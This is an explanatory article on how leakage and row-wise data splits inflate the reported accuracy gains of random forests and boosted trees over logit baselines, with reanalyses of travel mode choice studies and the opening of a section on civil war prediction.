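# How flawed validation inflates the reported gains of machine-learning models over simple baselines

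## Comparing a machine-learning model with a logit baseline

*A comparative study of machine learning classifiers for modeling travel mode choice* (Hagenauer and Helbich, 2017) reported that a random forest, a machine-learning model built from hundreds of decision trees, predicted how Dutch travellers made their trips with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for a multinomial logit model. *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers* (Hillel, 2020) repeated the comparison with all of each person's trips in either the training data or the test data. The random forest then scored 58.3% and the logit model 57.7%.

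Both models are classifiers, which take facts about a case (the length of a trip, the age of a patient, the income of a country) and return a category or a probability for each category. Researchers in medicine, economics and political science have used logistic regression and multinomial logit, its extension to more than two categories, for decades. Many newer studies use one of these models as a baseline and measure how much better a more flexible model predicts. Readers tend to take a large improvement over the baseline as evidence of patterns that the simpler model misses.

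A machine-learning model's lead over a logit baseline is sometimes real, but it can also come from a faulty test, and faulty tests are common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 22 papers from 17 fields that documented leakage, a family of testing errors, in their own disciplines. The errors affected 294 published studies. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their count as a lower bound. It doesn't show what share of all published work has these errors, and many of the listed studies made no comparison with a logit model.

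### The two logit models

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input x by a weight b, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability of a "yes". A sum z of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the outcomes in the data most probable. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = z, so one more unit of an input always adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds. If an input's weight is 0.7, each extra unit roughly doubles the odds, whatever the other inputs are. If the effect of age differs between men and women, or reverses after sixty, the model can't represent this unless the analyst adds a term for it.

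Multinomial logit covers three or more options. Economists usually derive it from utility. A traveller gets utility Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ from option i, where Vᵢ is the part a researcher can compute from observed facts and εᵢ is everything unobserved, and the traveller takes the option with the highest total. If the unobserved parts are independent of one another and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) of standard scale, the probability of choosing option i among J options is

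P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + … + e^(V_J))

Suppose the utilities are 1 for the car, 0 for the bus and −1 for walking. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 4.09, so the model gives the car 67%, the bus 24% and walking 9%. With only two options, the formula reduces to logistic regression on the difference in utility. In *Logit*, Train (2003) calls the logit model the easiest and most widely used model of discrete choice, and attributes its popularity to its closed formula and easy interpretation. R. Duncan Luce first derived the formula in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities. Daniel McFadden completed the link to utility in 1974 by showing that the formula implies this distribution for the unobserved part.

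"Logit" can refer to two rather different baselines. A transport economist writes the utility of each travel option by hand, so that the utility of the bus, for example, depends on its fare and journey time. In most machine-learning comparisons, as Hillel notes, the baseline is a regression with an automatic penalty on large weights and no hand-written utilities. A carefully specified utility model may well be harder to beat, so the reported gain may depend on which baseline a study used.

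### How flexible models differ

A logit model computes its probabilities from a formula the analyst chose beforehand. Machine-learning models estimate the probabilities directly and learn the shape of the relationship from the data, according to *A prediction and behavioural analysis of machine learning methods* (Martín-Baos, López-Gómez and colleagues, 2023).

A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the trip under two kilometres? does the household own a car?) that ends in a prediction based on the training rows with the same answers. The algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the training rows, typically with only a few randomly chosen inputs available at each question. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, trees by default keep splitting until every end point, or leaf, holds rows of a single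 outcome. With noisy data, a leaf often holds only one or two rows, so the forest comes close to containing a copy of its training data.

Boosted trees are also an ensemble, but the algorithm adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones combined. The trees are usually small. XGBoost, a popular version, limits them by default to six successive questions and penalises extreme values, which limits memorisation. Making the trees deeper and adding more of them removes that restraint.

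A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a non-linear function to each sum. When the task is to choose among categories, the last layer is usually the multinomial logit formula given above, under the name softmax. One can therefore think of such a network as a logit model that constructs its own inputs. Without hidden layers, the network is a plain multinomial logit, and Hillel fitted one of the baselines this way.

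The amount each model can store matters most for a fair comparison. A logit model with 16 numerical inputs and four options has 51 free weights, with 17 for each option except the reference. Fitted to a hundred thousand rows, those 51 weights can only summarise the data and cannot store any single row. A forest of several hundred full-grown trees on the same data may have millions of leaves. This extra capacity allows the forest to capture real patterns that the logit formula rules out, but also to reproduce the outcomes of individual training rows.

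### Testing on rows outside the training data

A model that can memorise its training rows will score close to 100% on them, so that score doesn't show how well it predicts new data. In a holdout test, the analyst sets aside part of the data, often 30%, fits the model on the rest and scores it on the part set aside. With few rows, the score depends heavily on which ones land in the test set by chance. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) advises against using holdout tests on small datasets to evaluate or select models.

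Cross-validation uses the data more thoroughly than a holdout split. The analyst divides the data into k parts, or folds, usually five or ten, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the one left out. The analyst repeats this until every fold has served as the test set, then averages the k scores. In *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4% over twenty repeated holdout splits, and from 85.8% to 90.8% over twenty repeats of five-fold cross-validation. A ten-point gap between two models could therefore be pure noise under the holdout scheme.

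Flexible models also have settings that the fitting procedure does not determine, called hyperparameters, such as the depth of the trees or the strength of a penalty. To tune them, the analyst tries several values, scores each on data outside the training rows and keeps the best. The winning score is slightly too good because the analyst picked it for being high. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) distinguishes flat from nested cross-validation. Flat cross-validation uses the same folds to choose the settings and estimate performance. In nested cross-validation, an outer round holds back each fold in turn, an inner round tunes the model by cross-validation within the remaining data, and the analyst then scores the tuned model on the held-back fold. The outer score therefore describes the whole routine, including tuning.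 With twenty candidate settings and five folds in each round, flat cross-validation takes 100 model fits and nested cross-validation takes 505.

Sources disagree on whether nested cross-validation is worth the extra computation. The 2018 paper argues that it is usually unnecessary for picking a classifier, and a bias that affects all candidates about equally need not change which one is picked. Raschka recommends it for comparing algorithms on small datasets. His advice seems safer for a published gap between a model and its baseline, because the size of the gap is part of the claim. Making choices outside the folds can greatly inflate measured accuracy. In one demonstration in *Model validation in machine learning*, selection on the whole dataset led to 56 correct answers out of 60, while selection repeated inside each training portion led to 31, which is about chance.

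A single held-out test set also keeps tuning separate from the final score, and it takes less computation. Martín-Baos and colleagues put 70% of each dataset in a training set, tuned by five-fold cross-validation within it, and used the other 30% only for testing.

With any of these schemes, the analyst must also choose whether to assign records to folds individually or in groups. A row-wise split assigns each record separately, regardless of whom it belongs to, while a grouped split keeps all the records of a person, household or hospital in the same fold. The right choice depends on what the study claims. A model meant to predict next week's trips by the same five hundred commuters can reasonably be trained on their earlier trips. But if the model is meant for travellers in general, it should be tested on people who are not in the training data, because in use it will have no earlier trips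 by the people it has to predict. External validation tests the finished model on data collected separately, for instance in a later year or in another place.

### Accuracy, AUC and log loss

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. It is simple to understand but can mislead when one outcome is rare. If war breaks out in one country-year out of a hundred, a model that always predicts "no war" is 99% accurate.

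The AUC (area under the curve) avoids that problem because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two patients who fell ill had predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who stayed healthy had risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, five are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, which is a drawback for anyone who needs accurate probabilities.

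Log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, judges the probabilities. For N cases it is

log loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that actually occurred. Lower is better. A case costs 0.11 if the model gave the true outcome 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%, so a few confident mistakes can ruin the average. Hillel argues that travel research should prefer this kind of score, since a model can raise its accuracy by predicting the commonest option too often.

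*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared logistic regression with a random forest on 100 datasets, using six common metrics. For 31% of the datasets, the winner depended on the metric.

### Eight kinds of leakage

The errors that Kapoor and Narayanan counted are all forms of leakage, in which the model or its evaluation uses information that would not be available when predicting the cases the claim is about. They define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Because this relationship does not hold in the cases of interest, the study's score is usually too high. They divide leakage into eight types.

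| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | A researcher scores the model on the same patients who supplied the training data. |
| Pre-processing on training and test data together | An analyst copies rows of a rare outcome to balance the data, and only then splits it, so copies land on both sides. |
| Feature selection on training and test data together | A team picks the twenty genes that best track a disease in all patients, then sets some of those patients aside as a test. |
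| Duplicates | The same X-ray is in the collection twice, once in the training set and once in the test set. |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from, among other things, the use of drugs against high blood pressure. |
| Temporal leakage | A model meant to forecast trains on data from 2015 and faces a test on 2012. |
| Non-independence of training and test data | Tissue images from one patient are on both sides, while the claim concerns new patients. |
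| Sampling bias in the test data | A study of autism prediction leaves out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. |

The top four rows list failures to keep training and test data apart, which a careful reader can find in the code. Illegitimate features are harder to find because there is no general rule for which inputs are fair, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify theirs from knowledge of the subject. For example, a drug prescription is a fair input for predicting a stroke, but not for predicting the condition the drug treats.

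The bottom three rows concern a mismatch between the test data and the claim. They include errors that earlier work did not call leakage, such as dropping borderline cases, which passes nothing from the test rows to the model during training. Kapoor and Narayanan include this error because, as with other leakage, a spurious correlation causes it and the result is an overestimate. They do not count dependence between training and test rows as leakage if the claim is about cases with the same dependence, as with the five hundred commuters above. Whether a split leaks therefore depends on the claim as well as the split.

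### From an inflated score to a false gap

Leakage makes scores too high. It does not follow that it makes the gap between two scores too large. Call the amount by which a validation score exceeds the score on new cases of the relevant kind its inflation. Each model's published score is its true score plus its inflation, and subtracting the baseline's from the flexible model's gives

reported gap = true gap + (inflation of the flexible model − inflation of the baseline)

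So an error that raises both models' scores equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, even though both published scores are wrong. An obvious proxy for the outcome can have this effect, because a weighted sum can exploit it about as well as a random forest can. Hillel found something close to this in a second travel dataset, where removing the recorded duration and cost of the trips lowered the scores of both the random forest and the logit model by between five and six points. An error that rewards memorising widens the gap, because only the machine-learning model can take advantage of it. The bracket can in principle also be negative, in which case the faulty test hides a real advantage.

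In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 trips, of which 600 have a near-copy in the training data (the same person on the same route, usually by the same means of transport). A memorising model gets 95% of those 600 right because it has in effect stored the answers, and 60% of the other 400. That makes 570 + 240 = 810 correct trips, or 81%. A logit model cannot store single trips and scores 59% on both groups, so the study reports a gap of 22 points. On trips by new travellers, which have no near-copies in the training data, the gap is 60 − 59 = 1 point. The other 21 points come entirely from inflation of the memorising model's score, since the logit model's score is not inflated.

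The inflation equals the share of test rows with a near-copy multiplied by the difference between the model's accuracy on copied rows and on new ones, which here is 0.6 × (95 − 60) = 21 points. If 10% of the rows had copies, the reported gap would be 4.5 points, and if 90% did, it would be 32.5. The model's accuracy on new trips has little effect on the reported gap. If the memorising model had scored only 57% on new trips, two points below the logit model, it would still have scored 79.8% overall and won the published comparison by almost 21 points.

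Copied rows also inflate the scores of real logit models, but less than those of more flexible models. Roth planted duplicates of test rows in the training data across as many as 2,047 datasets and measured how much the AUC rose for six kinds of model. At a 10% duplication rate, the standardised effect was smallest for naive Bayes (a very simple probability model), followed by logistic regression, XGBoost, random forests, nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar stored rows) and single unrestricted decision trees. The differences between models grew with the duplication rate. A decision tree's AUC rose by 0.011 more than logistic regression's at 5% duplication, and by 0.064 more at 30%. In Hillel's rerun on the Dutch travel data, switching from a row-wise to a grouped split lowered the random forest's score by 33 points and the logit model's by a tenth of a point, though boosted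 trees kept a lead of almost four points over the logit model.

A study can report a misleading gap even without leakage. It can handicap its baseline, for example by withholding inputs from it or leaving it untuned. The gap over that baseline is then real, but a properly built logit model would close some or all of it. The identity above does not reveal this problem, because neither score need be inflated. A study can also try many versions of the new model and report the best of their noisy test scores, which inflates only the new model's score. In Roth's experiments, picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, compared with picking one at random.

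## Travel mode choice: trips by the same person on both sides of the split

Transport planners want to know how people will travel if a city adds a tram line, raises parking charges or closes a road to cars. Their models use details of the trip and the traveller to estimate a probability for each mode of transport, usually walking, cycling, public transport and car. Planners add up these probabilities over all trips to estimate each mode's share of the traffic.

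Multinomial logit and its extensions have dominated travel mode choice modeling since the 1970s. *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to logit's statistical foundations and its realistic account of individual choices. Planners can also read its weights directly. In a logit model that Zhao's team fitted to commuters at the University of Michigan, a minute of driving has a weight of −0.075 and a dollar of parking has a weight of −0.148, so saving a minute of driving is worth about 50 cents of parking. Planners use trade-offs like this to judge whether a faster road or bus line justifies its cost.

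Much of the data comes from travel diaries, in which survey respondents record every trip they make over a period that may be a single day or several weeks. The trips in a diary are far from independent. Someone who drives to work in the morning usually has to drive home in the evening, because the car is at work. The same person will probably drive again the next day, and if a child comes along, a household diary has a second row for the same journey. Hillel calls a trip a return trip if it reverses the start and end of another trip by the same person, a repeated trip if it has the same start and end, and a shared trip if it has the same start, end and departure time as a trip by another member of the household.

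A row-wise split may put a person's drive to work in the training set and their drive home in the test set, with the same distance, personal details and travel mode to predict.

### How many test trips have a match in the training data

Hillel measured how often this happens in the data of three published studies. *Travel Mode Choice* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used Mobidrive, a six-week diary with 52,265 trips by 361 people, or about 145 trips each. Hagenauer and Helbich used 230,608 trips by 69,918 people from the Dutch National Travel Survey. *Recreating Passenger Mode Choice-Sets for Transport Simulation* (Hillel, Elshafie and Jin, 2018) used a one-day London diary with 81,096 trips by 31,954 people, and kept each household on one side of the split. The other two teams split by trip.

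Hillel matched Mobidrive trips by their start and end zones, and London trips by their reported start and end locations. The public Dutch file contains no locations or person labels, so he reconstructed the people from the model's inputs. The share of green space and the mix of land uses identify a postcode area. Age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, cars, bicycles and driving licence then usually single out one person within it. This produced 45,036 apparent people, fewer than the real number because some neighbours have identical details. He counted two trips by the same apparent person as a match if their straight-line distances differed by no more than 100 metres, which will have produced some false matches.

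He then drew 10,000 random row-wise test sets from each dataset and counted the test trips that matched a training trip with the same mode.

| Data | Matched test trips, 10% test set (as in ten-fold cross-validation) | Matched test trips, 30% test set |
|---|---|---|
| Mobidrive | 95.6% | 94.1% |
| Dutch survey, original trips | 65.3% | 53.5% |
| Dutch survey, modes balanced as in the published study | 75.7% | 70.7% |
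| London | 67.5% | 57.9% |

Even with a one-day diary, many test trips were made by someone who also has a trip in the training data, since most people who leave home also come back. The proportion is higher when the test set is smaller, because more of each person's other trips are left for training. Moving from a single holdout test to ten-fold cross-validation, normally an improvement, therefore makes this error worse.

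A match is also a good guide to the mode being predicted. In London, 97% of the trips with any match had at least one by the same mode. The main exception is shared trips in Mobidrive, where the figure is only 46% because that survey counts driving a car and riding in one as different modes.

A deep decision tree can identify people without a person label, in much the same way as Hillel did. It can split on green space, land use, age, income and distance until a leaf holds only one person's trips of one length, and then return the mode of those trips. A logit model can't do this because it has only one weight for each input and mode.

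### Mobidrive: three causes of a 27-point gap

Chang and colleagues predicted nine travel modes, including motorcycle, light rail, car driver and car passenger. In five-fold cross-validation, their random forest scored 80.4% and their logit model 53.3%. Hillel reran the comparison with the published settings, using library defaults where the paper gave none, then corrected the errors one at a time.

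| Test | Logit | Random forest | Boosted trees | Forest minus logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, row-wise | 53.3% | 80.4% | 77.8% | 27.1 points |
| Rerun, row-wise, logit inputs scaled | 67.1% | 87.9% | 75.4% | 20.8 points |
| Split by household | 63.9% | 66.3% | 61.9% | 2.4 points |
| Split by household, without recorded duration and cost | 58.2% | 61.1% | 51.5% | 2.9 points |

The logit model gained almost 14 points before Hillel changed the split. He had put its inputs on a common scale, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and he suspects that Chang and colleagues had not. Logistic regression in scikit-learn penalises large weights by default, and an input that runs from 0 to 1 needs a much larger weight than one that runs into the thousands to have the same effect. Without scaling, the penalty therefore falls very unevenly, and the fitting algorithm may also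 reach its step limit before it finds the best weights. Trees don't have this problem, because a question such as "is the trip longer than two kilometres?" divides the rows the same way whatever the unit.

Hillel can't confirm the suspicion because the paper does not list all its settings, but the support vector machine's result is some evidence for it. This classifier compares rows by their distance from one another, so it also needs scaled inputs, and its score doubled in the rerun, from 36.6% to 73.4%.

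Splitting by household then removed more than 18 points of the forest's remaining 21-point lead over the logit model. The forest lost 21.6 points and the logit model 3.2. The logit model lost more than it did on the Dutch data, probably because with only 361 people, even a model with one weight per input can adapt a little to the individuals in the training set.

Using a trip's recorded duration and cost as inputs is a different kind of error. A three-kilometre trip that took 36 minutes averaged five kilometres an hour, so it was almost certainly a walk. A fare rules out walking. Deleting the duration column is not enough if the departure and arrival times stay in, because the duration is the difference between them. None of these records exist before the trip, so a model that uses them is identifying the mode of a past trip rather than predicting a choice.

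These inputs helped the forest and the logit model about equally, but they helped boosted trees more. Without the two inputs, boosted trees lost over ten points and finished well behind the logit model, so the same error can distort one machine-learning model's comparison with the logit model without affecting another's.

The share of the gap that each cause explains depends on the order of the corrections. The forest in the rerun also scored 7.5 points higher than the published one on the same kind of split, perhaps because Hillel let its trees grow without limit. The gap between the published forest's 80.4% and the scaled logit model's 67.1% is 13 points, so by that comparison poor scaling would explain half of the original 27.

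The corrected figures also call for caution, because Hillel did not retune the models for the household split, and settings that suit a row-wise test tend to allow too much memorising. Boosted trees and the support vector machine, which ended about seven and eight points behind the logit model, might do better with settings chosen for the household split.

### The Dutch survey: copying trips before splitting them

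The Dutch rerun reproduces the published scores closely, so differences in software can't explain what happened when Hillel changed the split.

| Model | As published, row-wise | Rerun, row-wise | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 56.1% | 57.8% | 57.7% |
| Neural network | 60.6% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| Boosted trees | 80.1% | 81.4% | 61.4% |
| Support vector machine | 82.5% | 79.9% | 45.2% |
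| Bagged trees | 90.6% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 91.4% | 58.3% |

Bagged trees are a random forest in which every question can use any of the inputs. They and the forest, both made of full-grown trees, had the highest scores on the row-wise split and fell by about 33 points. The support vector machine fell even further, to 12 points below the logit model. The neural network lost less than half a point and moved from fifth place to second. It had a single hidden layer of 48 units and a penalty on large weights, so it had little capacity to memorise individual trips. The row-wise split therefore favoured the models that could memorise trips, rather than machine-learning models in general.

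Hagenauer and Helbich also altered the data before splitting it. Car trips made up 55% of the survey and public transport only 4%. To keep the models from neglecting the rarer modes, they gave each mode 57,652 rows. They discarded more than half of the car trips and drew trips by the other modes repeatedly to reach that number. The survey had only 9,300 public transport trips, so each appears 6.2 times on average.

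Those extra rows are exact copies. If a row has five or six copies elsewhere in the data and each has a 90% chance of landing in the nine training folds, the chance that none of them does is well under 1%. So almost every public transport row in the test data also appeared in the training data. A forest can classify such a row correctly without learning anything about public transport. Across the whole dataset, balancing raised the share of matched test trips from 65.3% to 75.7%. Splitting by person also removes this problem, because it keeps all copies of a trip on the same side of the split.

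Balancing causes another problem that a better split doesn't fix. It produces a test set in which a quarter of all trips are by public transport, unlike real Dutch travel. Martín-Baos and colleagues found that balancing lowers the performance of the logit model and raises that of the machine-learning models. They name it as the second reason, after the row-wise split, why the published gap was so large.

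On the original mix of trips, split by person, Hillel's logit model scored 65.9%, the random forest 68.7% and boosted trees 68.8%. All the scores are higher than on the balanced data, because a model gains accuracy by predicting the car in uncertain cases. The forest's lead over the logit model is also larger, at 2.8 points instead of 0.6. Martín-Baos and colleagues later tuned their models afresh on 100,000 of the same trips, also split by person, and got 65.9% for the logit model, 69.0% for a random forest and 69.8% for XGBoost.

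A lead of three to four points is therefore a better estimate for tree ensembles on the Dutch data than the near-tie on balanced data. Some of that lead may still come from leakage, because the file has no household labels. If a couple drove to the same party, a split by person can put one partner's trip in the training set and the other's in the test set. In the London diary, 37% of all trips belong to a set of shared trips made by the same mode.

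### London: choosing the wrong model

In the Mobidrive and Dutch studies, the row-wise split gave a finished model a misleading score. A row-wise split can also lead an analyst to build a worse model, as Hillel showed with the London data. He tuned and trained models on trips from the first two survey years and kept the third year, 2014/15, for external validation. He tuned both boosted trees and a logit model twice, once with row-wise folds and once with folds that kept households together.

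| Model and folds used for tuning | Log loss in cross-validation | Log loss on 2014/15 | Accuracy on 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, by household | 0.634 | 0.651 | 74.8% |
| Boosted trees, row-wise | 0.467 | 0.730 | 74.7% |
| Logit, by household | 0.679 | 0.693 | 73.6% |
| Logit, row-wise | 0.676 | 0.693 | 73.6% |

With row-wise folds, the search selected trees with a depth of 13, against 6 with household folds. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, and one of depth 13 has up to 8,192. The search also selected more trees (2,547 against 1,446) and a lower minimum weight of rows in a leaf (1 against 26). Each of these changes makes it easier for the model to memorize individual trips. This improved the scores during tuning, because about two thirds of the test trips had a match in the training folds, but it did not improve predictions for the following year's trips.

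Boosted trees beat the logit model by 0.209 in log loss on the row-wise scores. On the later year they lost to it by 0.037, so the validation error had reversed the ranking of the two models. Boosted trees tuned with household folds had a real lead of 0.042, and their cross-validated log loss was within 0.02 of the later result.

Accuracy hides nearly all of this. Both versions of the boosted trees predicted about 75% of the later trips correctly, a point more than the logit model, but they differed in how confident their predictions were. Taking e to the power of minus the log loss gives the typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) that a model assigned to the mode people actually chose. For the row-wise version, this was 63% in cross-validation but 48% on the later trips, compared with 50% for the logit model and 52% for the boosted trees tuned by household. The row-wise version's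 deeper trees made very confident predictions that relied on most trips having a near-copy, and log loss penalizes that confidence heavily when no copy exists.

Row-wise tuning gave the logit model a slightly weaker penalty, which did not change its score on the later year.

### Other studies and how they split their data

Hillel, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021) screened 574 records for *A systematic review of machine learning classification methodologies*, extracted data from 73 studies of travel mode choice, and identified five pitfalls likely to bias estimates of performance. In a re-analysis, Hillel counts 13 reviewed studies that used complete travel diaries, though he lists 14, and reports that all of them split the data row-wise. Their reported gaps between machine learning and simple baselines are therefore unreliable, though not necessarily inflated by 20 or 30 points. The inflation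 depends on how many trips each person recorded and how much the winning model could memorise.

Zhao and colleagues used a survey in which 1,163 people each answered about seven questions on how they would commute if the university replaced its buses with a new transit system. They describe the choice between splitting the data by answer and splitting it by person as an "open issue", and they split by answer because earlier studies commonly had. Their random forest scored 85.6% and their multinomial logit model 64.7%.

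According to the survey description, only the transit option varied from one question to the next. A respondent's estimated times for walking, cycling and driving to work presumably stayed the same, and together they nearly identify the respondent. The pattern of scores also resembles the Dutch one. Bagged and boosted trees scored about 85% and a support vector machine 77%, while a small neural network, at 64.6%, did no better than the logit model. Only a rerun that splits the data by person could show how much of the 21-point gap would remain, and without one it would be unwise to count the gap as evidence for the forest.

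Zhao and colleagues also tried a mixed logit model, which in theory suits repeated answers better because its weights can vary from person to person. It fitted the data much more closely than the plain logit but predicted slightly worse, at 63.1%, so the gap was not just the result of choosing the simplest kind of logit.

The largest comparison found a much smaller difference. In *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2021) ran 105 classifiers on surveys from the United States, London and Singapore, with samples of 1,000, 10,000 and up to 100,000 rows. The best machine-learning families beat the logit family by three to four percentage points. In the 35 earlier studies they collected, tree ensembles beat the logit family by about 15 to 20 points. The gap shrank this much when one team ran all the models in the same way, which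 fits the view that many of the earlier gaps were inflated.

Wang and colleagues drew random trips and used five-fold cross-validation, and they describe no step that keeps a person's trips in the same fold. How much this matters depends on the sample size. In a sample of 1,000 of the 781,831 trips in the American survey, hardly any two would come from the same household. With 100,000 trips, roughly half of the test trips would have another trip by the same household in the training data. The largest London sample is the whole diary.

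In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a large neural network rose from 57th place to 5th as the samples grew, while multinomial logit fell from 50th to 73rd. They attribute this to complex models needing more data, which is surely part of the explanation. But leakage also grew with the samples, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Their results also show how much the choice of logit baseline matters. They fitted the multinomial logit model in a specialised package, without a penalty on large weights. Ordinary penalised logistic regression, which is nearly the same model, did much better. On the London data, three versions of it scored between 73.1% and 73.5%, compared with 69.2% for the unpenalised logit model and 74.3% for gradient-boosted trees. Adding a penalty and a fuller set of inputs therefore removes most of the boosted trees' five-point lead over multinomial logit, as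 Wang and colleagues themselves suggest. The best classifier on these data, a boosting method built from trees that each split the data only once, still led penalised logistic regression by about three points.

Martín-Baos and colleagues tried to avoid the errors in the earlier work, but Hillel is one of their co-authors, so their study is not an independent check. They split the data by person or household for both tuning and the final test, and tuned every machine-learning model by the same procedure. On the test data, XGBoost was more accurate than multinomial logit by 3.9 percentage points in the Dutch survey, 2.2 in London and 5.6 in Optima, a small Swiss survey. The Swiss difference is the least certain of the three because it amounts to about 32 trips in a test set of fewer than 600.

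They also generated 12 artificial datasets in which nobody appears twice and the rule behind the choices is known. In one, the choices were random enough that even a perfect model would predict only about 67% of them correctly. Multinomial logit scored 66.3%, XGBoost 65.8% and a random forest 64.2%. In other datasets the true utilities were curved, so the linear logit model was deliberately misspecified, but it still scored within about two points of the best model. Real mode choice may contain a lot of variation that no model can predict from the recorded data, in which case a score of 91% should have looked suspicious.

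Planners also use logit to estimate what travellers would pay to save time, and the tree models did worse at this. Martín-Baos and colleagues found that the random forest and XGBoost gave no usable value for 41% to 57% of the cases in the Swiss and London surveys. The calculation depends on how the predicted probability responds to a small change in time or cost, but a tree's prediction moves in steps, so a small change often has no effect. A planner who needs these estimates might reasonably give up two to four points of accuracy for them.

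More recent work by a different team suggests that machine learning's lead can be larger than this. In *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) split their data by person, citing Hillel's work as the reason. One of their datasets is SwissMetro, a survey in which Swiss travellers chose between the train, the car and a proposed high-speed line. On people outside the training data, a random forest's log loss was 14% lower than multinomial logit's, XGBoost's was 7% lower and a neural network's was 1% lower. Four logit models with more elaborate structures barely improved on multinomial logit.

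The forest's lead fell from 38% on the training data to 14% on new people, but 14% is still a substantial improvement. In another of their surveys, about Covid vaccines, XGBoost's lead fell from 33% in training to 3% in the test. Both surveys asked about hypothetical choices, which may follow different patterns from the trips recorded in a diary. Still, the SwissMetro result is evidence that flexible models can have more than a marginal advantage when the data are split correctly.

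### When the model will serve people already in the data

One could defend the row-wise split for models that will serve people already in the data, like the model for the five hundred commuters. A navigation app that predicts how a regular user will travel tomorrow is a similar case. Splitting by person would underestimate its accuracy, because it would leave that user's past trips out of the training data.

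*The Need to Approximate the Use-Case in Clinical Machine Learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies that predict clinical outcomes from phones and body-worn sensors, and found that almost half split their data by record rather than by patient. Hillel cites the review as evidence that the problem is not limited to transport. The review argues that a test should imitate the intended use. A clinic wants to diagnose new patients, so the patients in the test must be new to the model. The risk is even greater in these studies than in travel studies, because a patient's diagnosis is usually the same in every recording, so a model can predict it just by recognising the patient.

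Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) responded to that paper in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a discussion that grew out of its peer review. Little warned that splitting by person is not always right either. If a study has few participants and they differ a great deal, a model may never have trained on anyone like the person it is tested on, and its score can come out too low. That concern is fair for Mobidrive, where a household split leaves only about 130 households for training, but it matters much less for the Dutch survey, which has tens of thousands of people.

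The right split depends on the use, but that does little to justify the published gaps. Even for the navigation app, a random row-wise split makes the test too easy, because the model can train on Thursday's trips to predict Monday's, and on the drive home to predict the drive out. A test for returning users should use earlier trips to predict later ones, for example by training on the first five weeks of Mobidrive and testing on the sixth. A test for either use should exclude copies of the same trip, such as those in the balanced Dutch data.

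If the flexible model may use a person's history, the logit baseline should have it too, for instance as an input for the mode that the person last used on the same route. Such an input can be a strong predictor. In the logit model of Zhao and colleagues, people who already cycled to work had 18 times the odds of choosing the bicycle over another mode, other things being equal. If only the flexible model can recover people's habits from their other trips, the comparison mostly measures the value of knowing those habits. A simple rule that repeats each person's last choice might do nearly as well as the forest.

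The Dutch study, *A comparative study of machine learning classifiers for modeling travel mode choice*, presents mode choice analysis as a tool for transport planning and policy. A plan for a city or a country mostly concerns people who never filled in a travel diary, so the relevant scores are those from the split by person.

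## Civil war onset: imputed data and proxies for the outcome

The main errors in the civil war studies occurred while researchers were preparing the data, before the splitting step that inflated scores in the travel studies. Three papers relied on imputed (filled-in) values that contained information about the outcome, and a fourth used proxies for the outcome as inputs.

The usual task is to predict whether a civil war will start in a given country in a given year. Each row is one country-year and lists facts such as income per head, population, terrain and form of government. Wang (2018), in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, counted 116 onsets among 7,140 country-years (1.6%) in a dataset that Hegre and Sambanis published in 2006. Accuracy means little when onsets are this rare, so researchers usually compare AUCs.

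Predicting the onset of a civil war is much harder than predicting whether one is under way. Most civil wars last longer than a year, so last year's situation predicts this year's quite well, but an onset is a change from last year's situation.

### Logit models built to explain past wars

The baselines in this field are three logit models, by Fearon and Laitin (2003), Collier and Hoeffler (2004), and Hegre and Sambanis (2006). All three teams wanted to know why civil wars start. Researchers with that aim choose inputs based on theory, then look at the size and sign of their weights. Ward and colleagues (2013) point out in *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* that Fearon and Laitin's article is not about predicting new cases. Fearon and Laitin use their fitted model to show how the chance of war over five years varies with income and ethnic homogeneity, and they find that income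 matters more.

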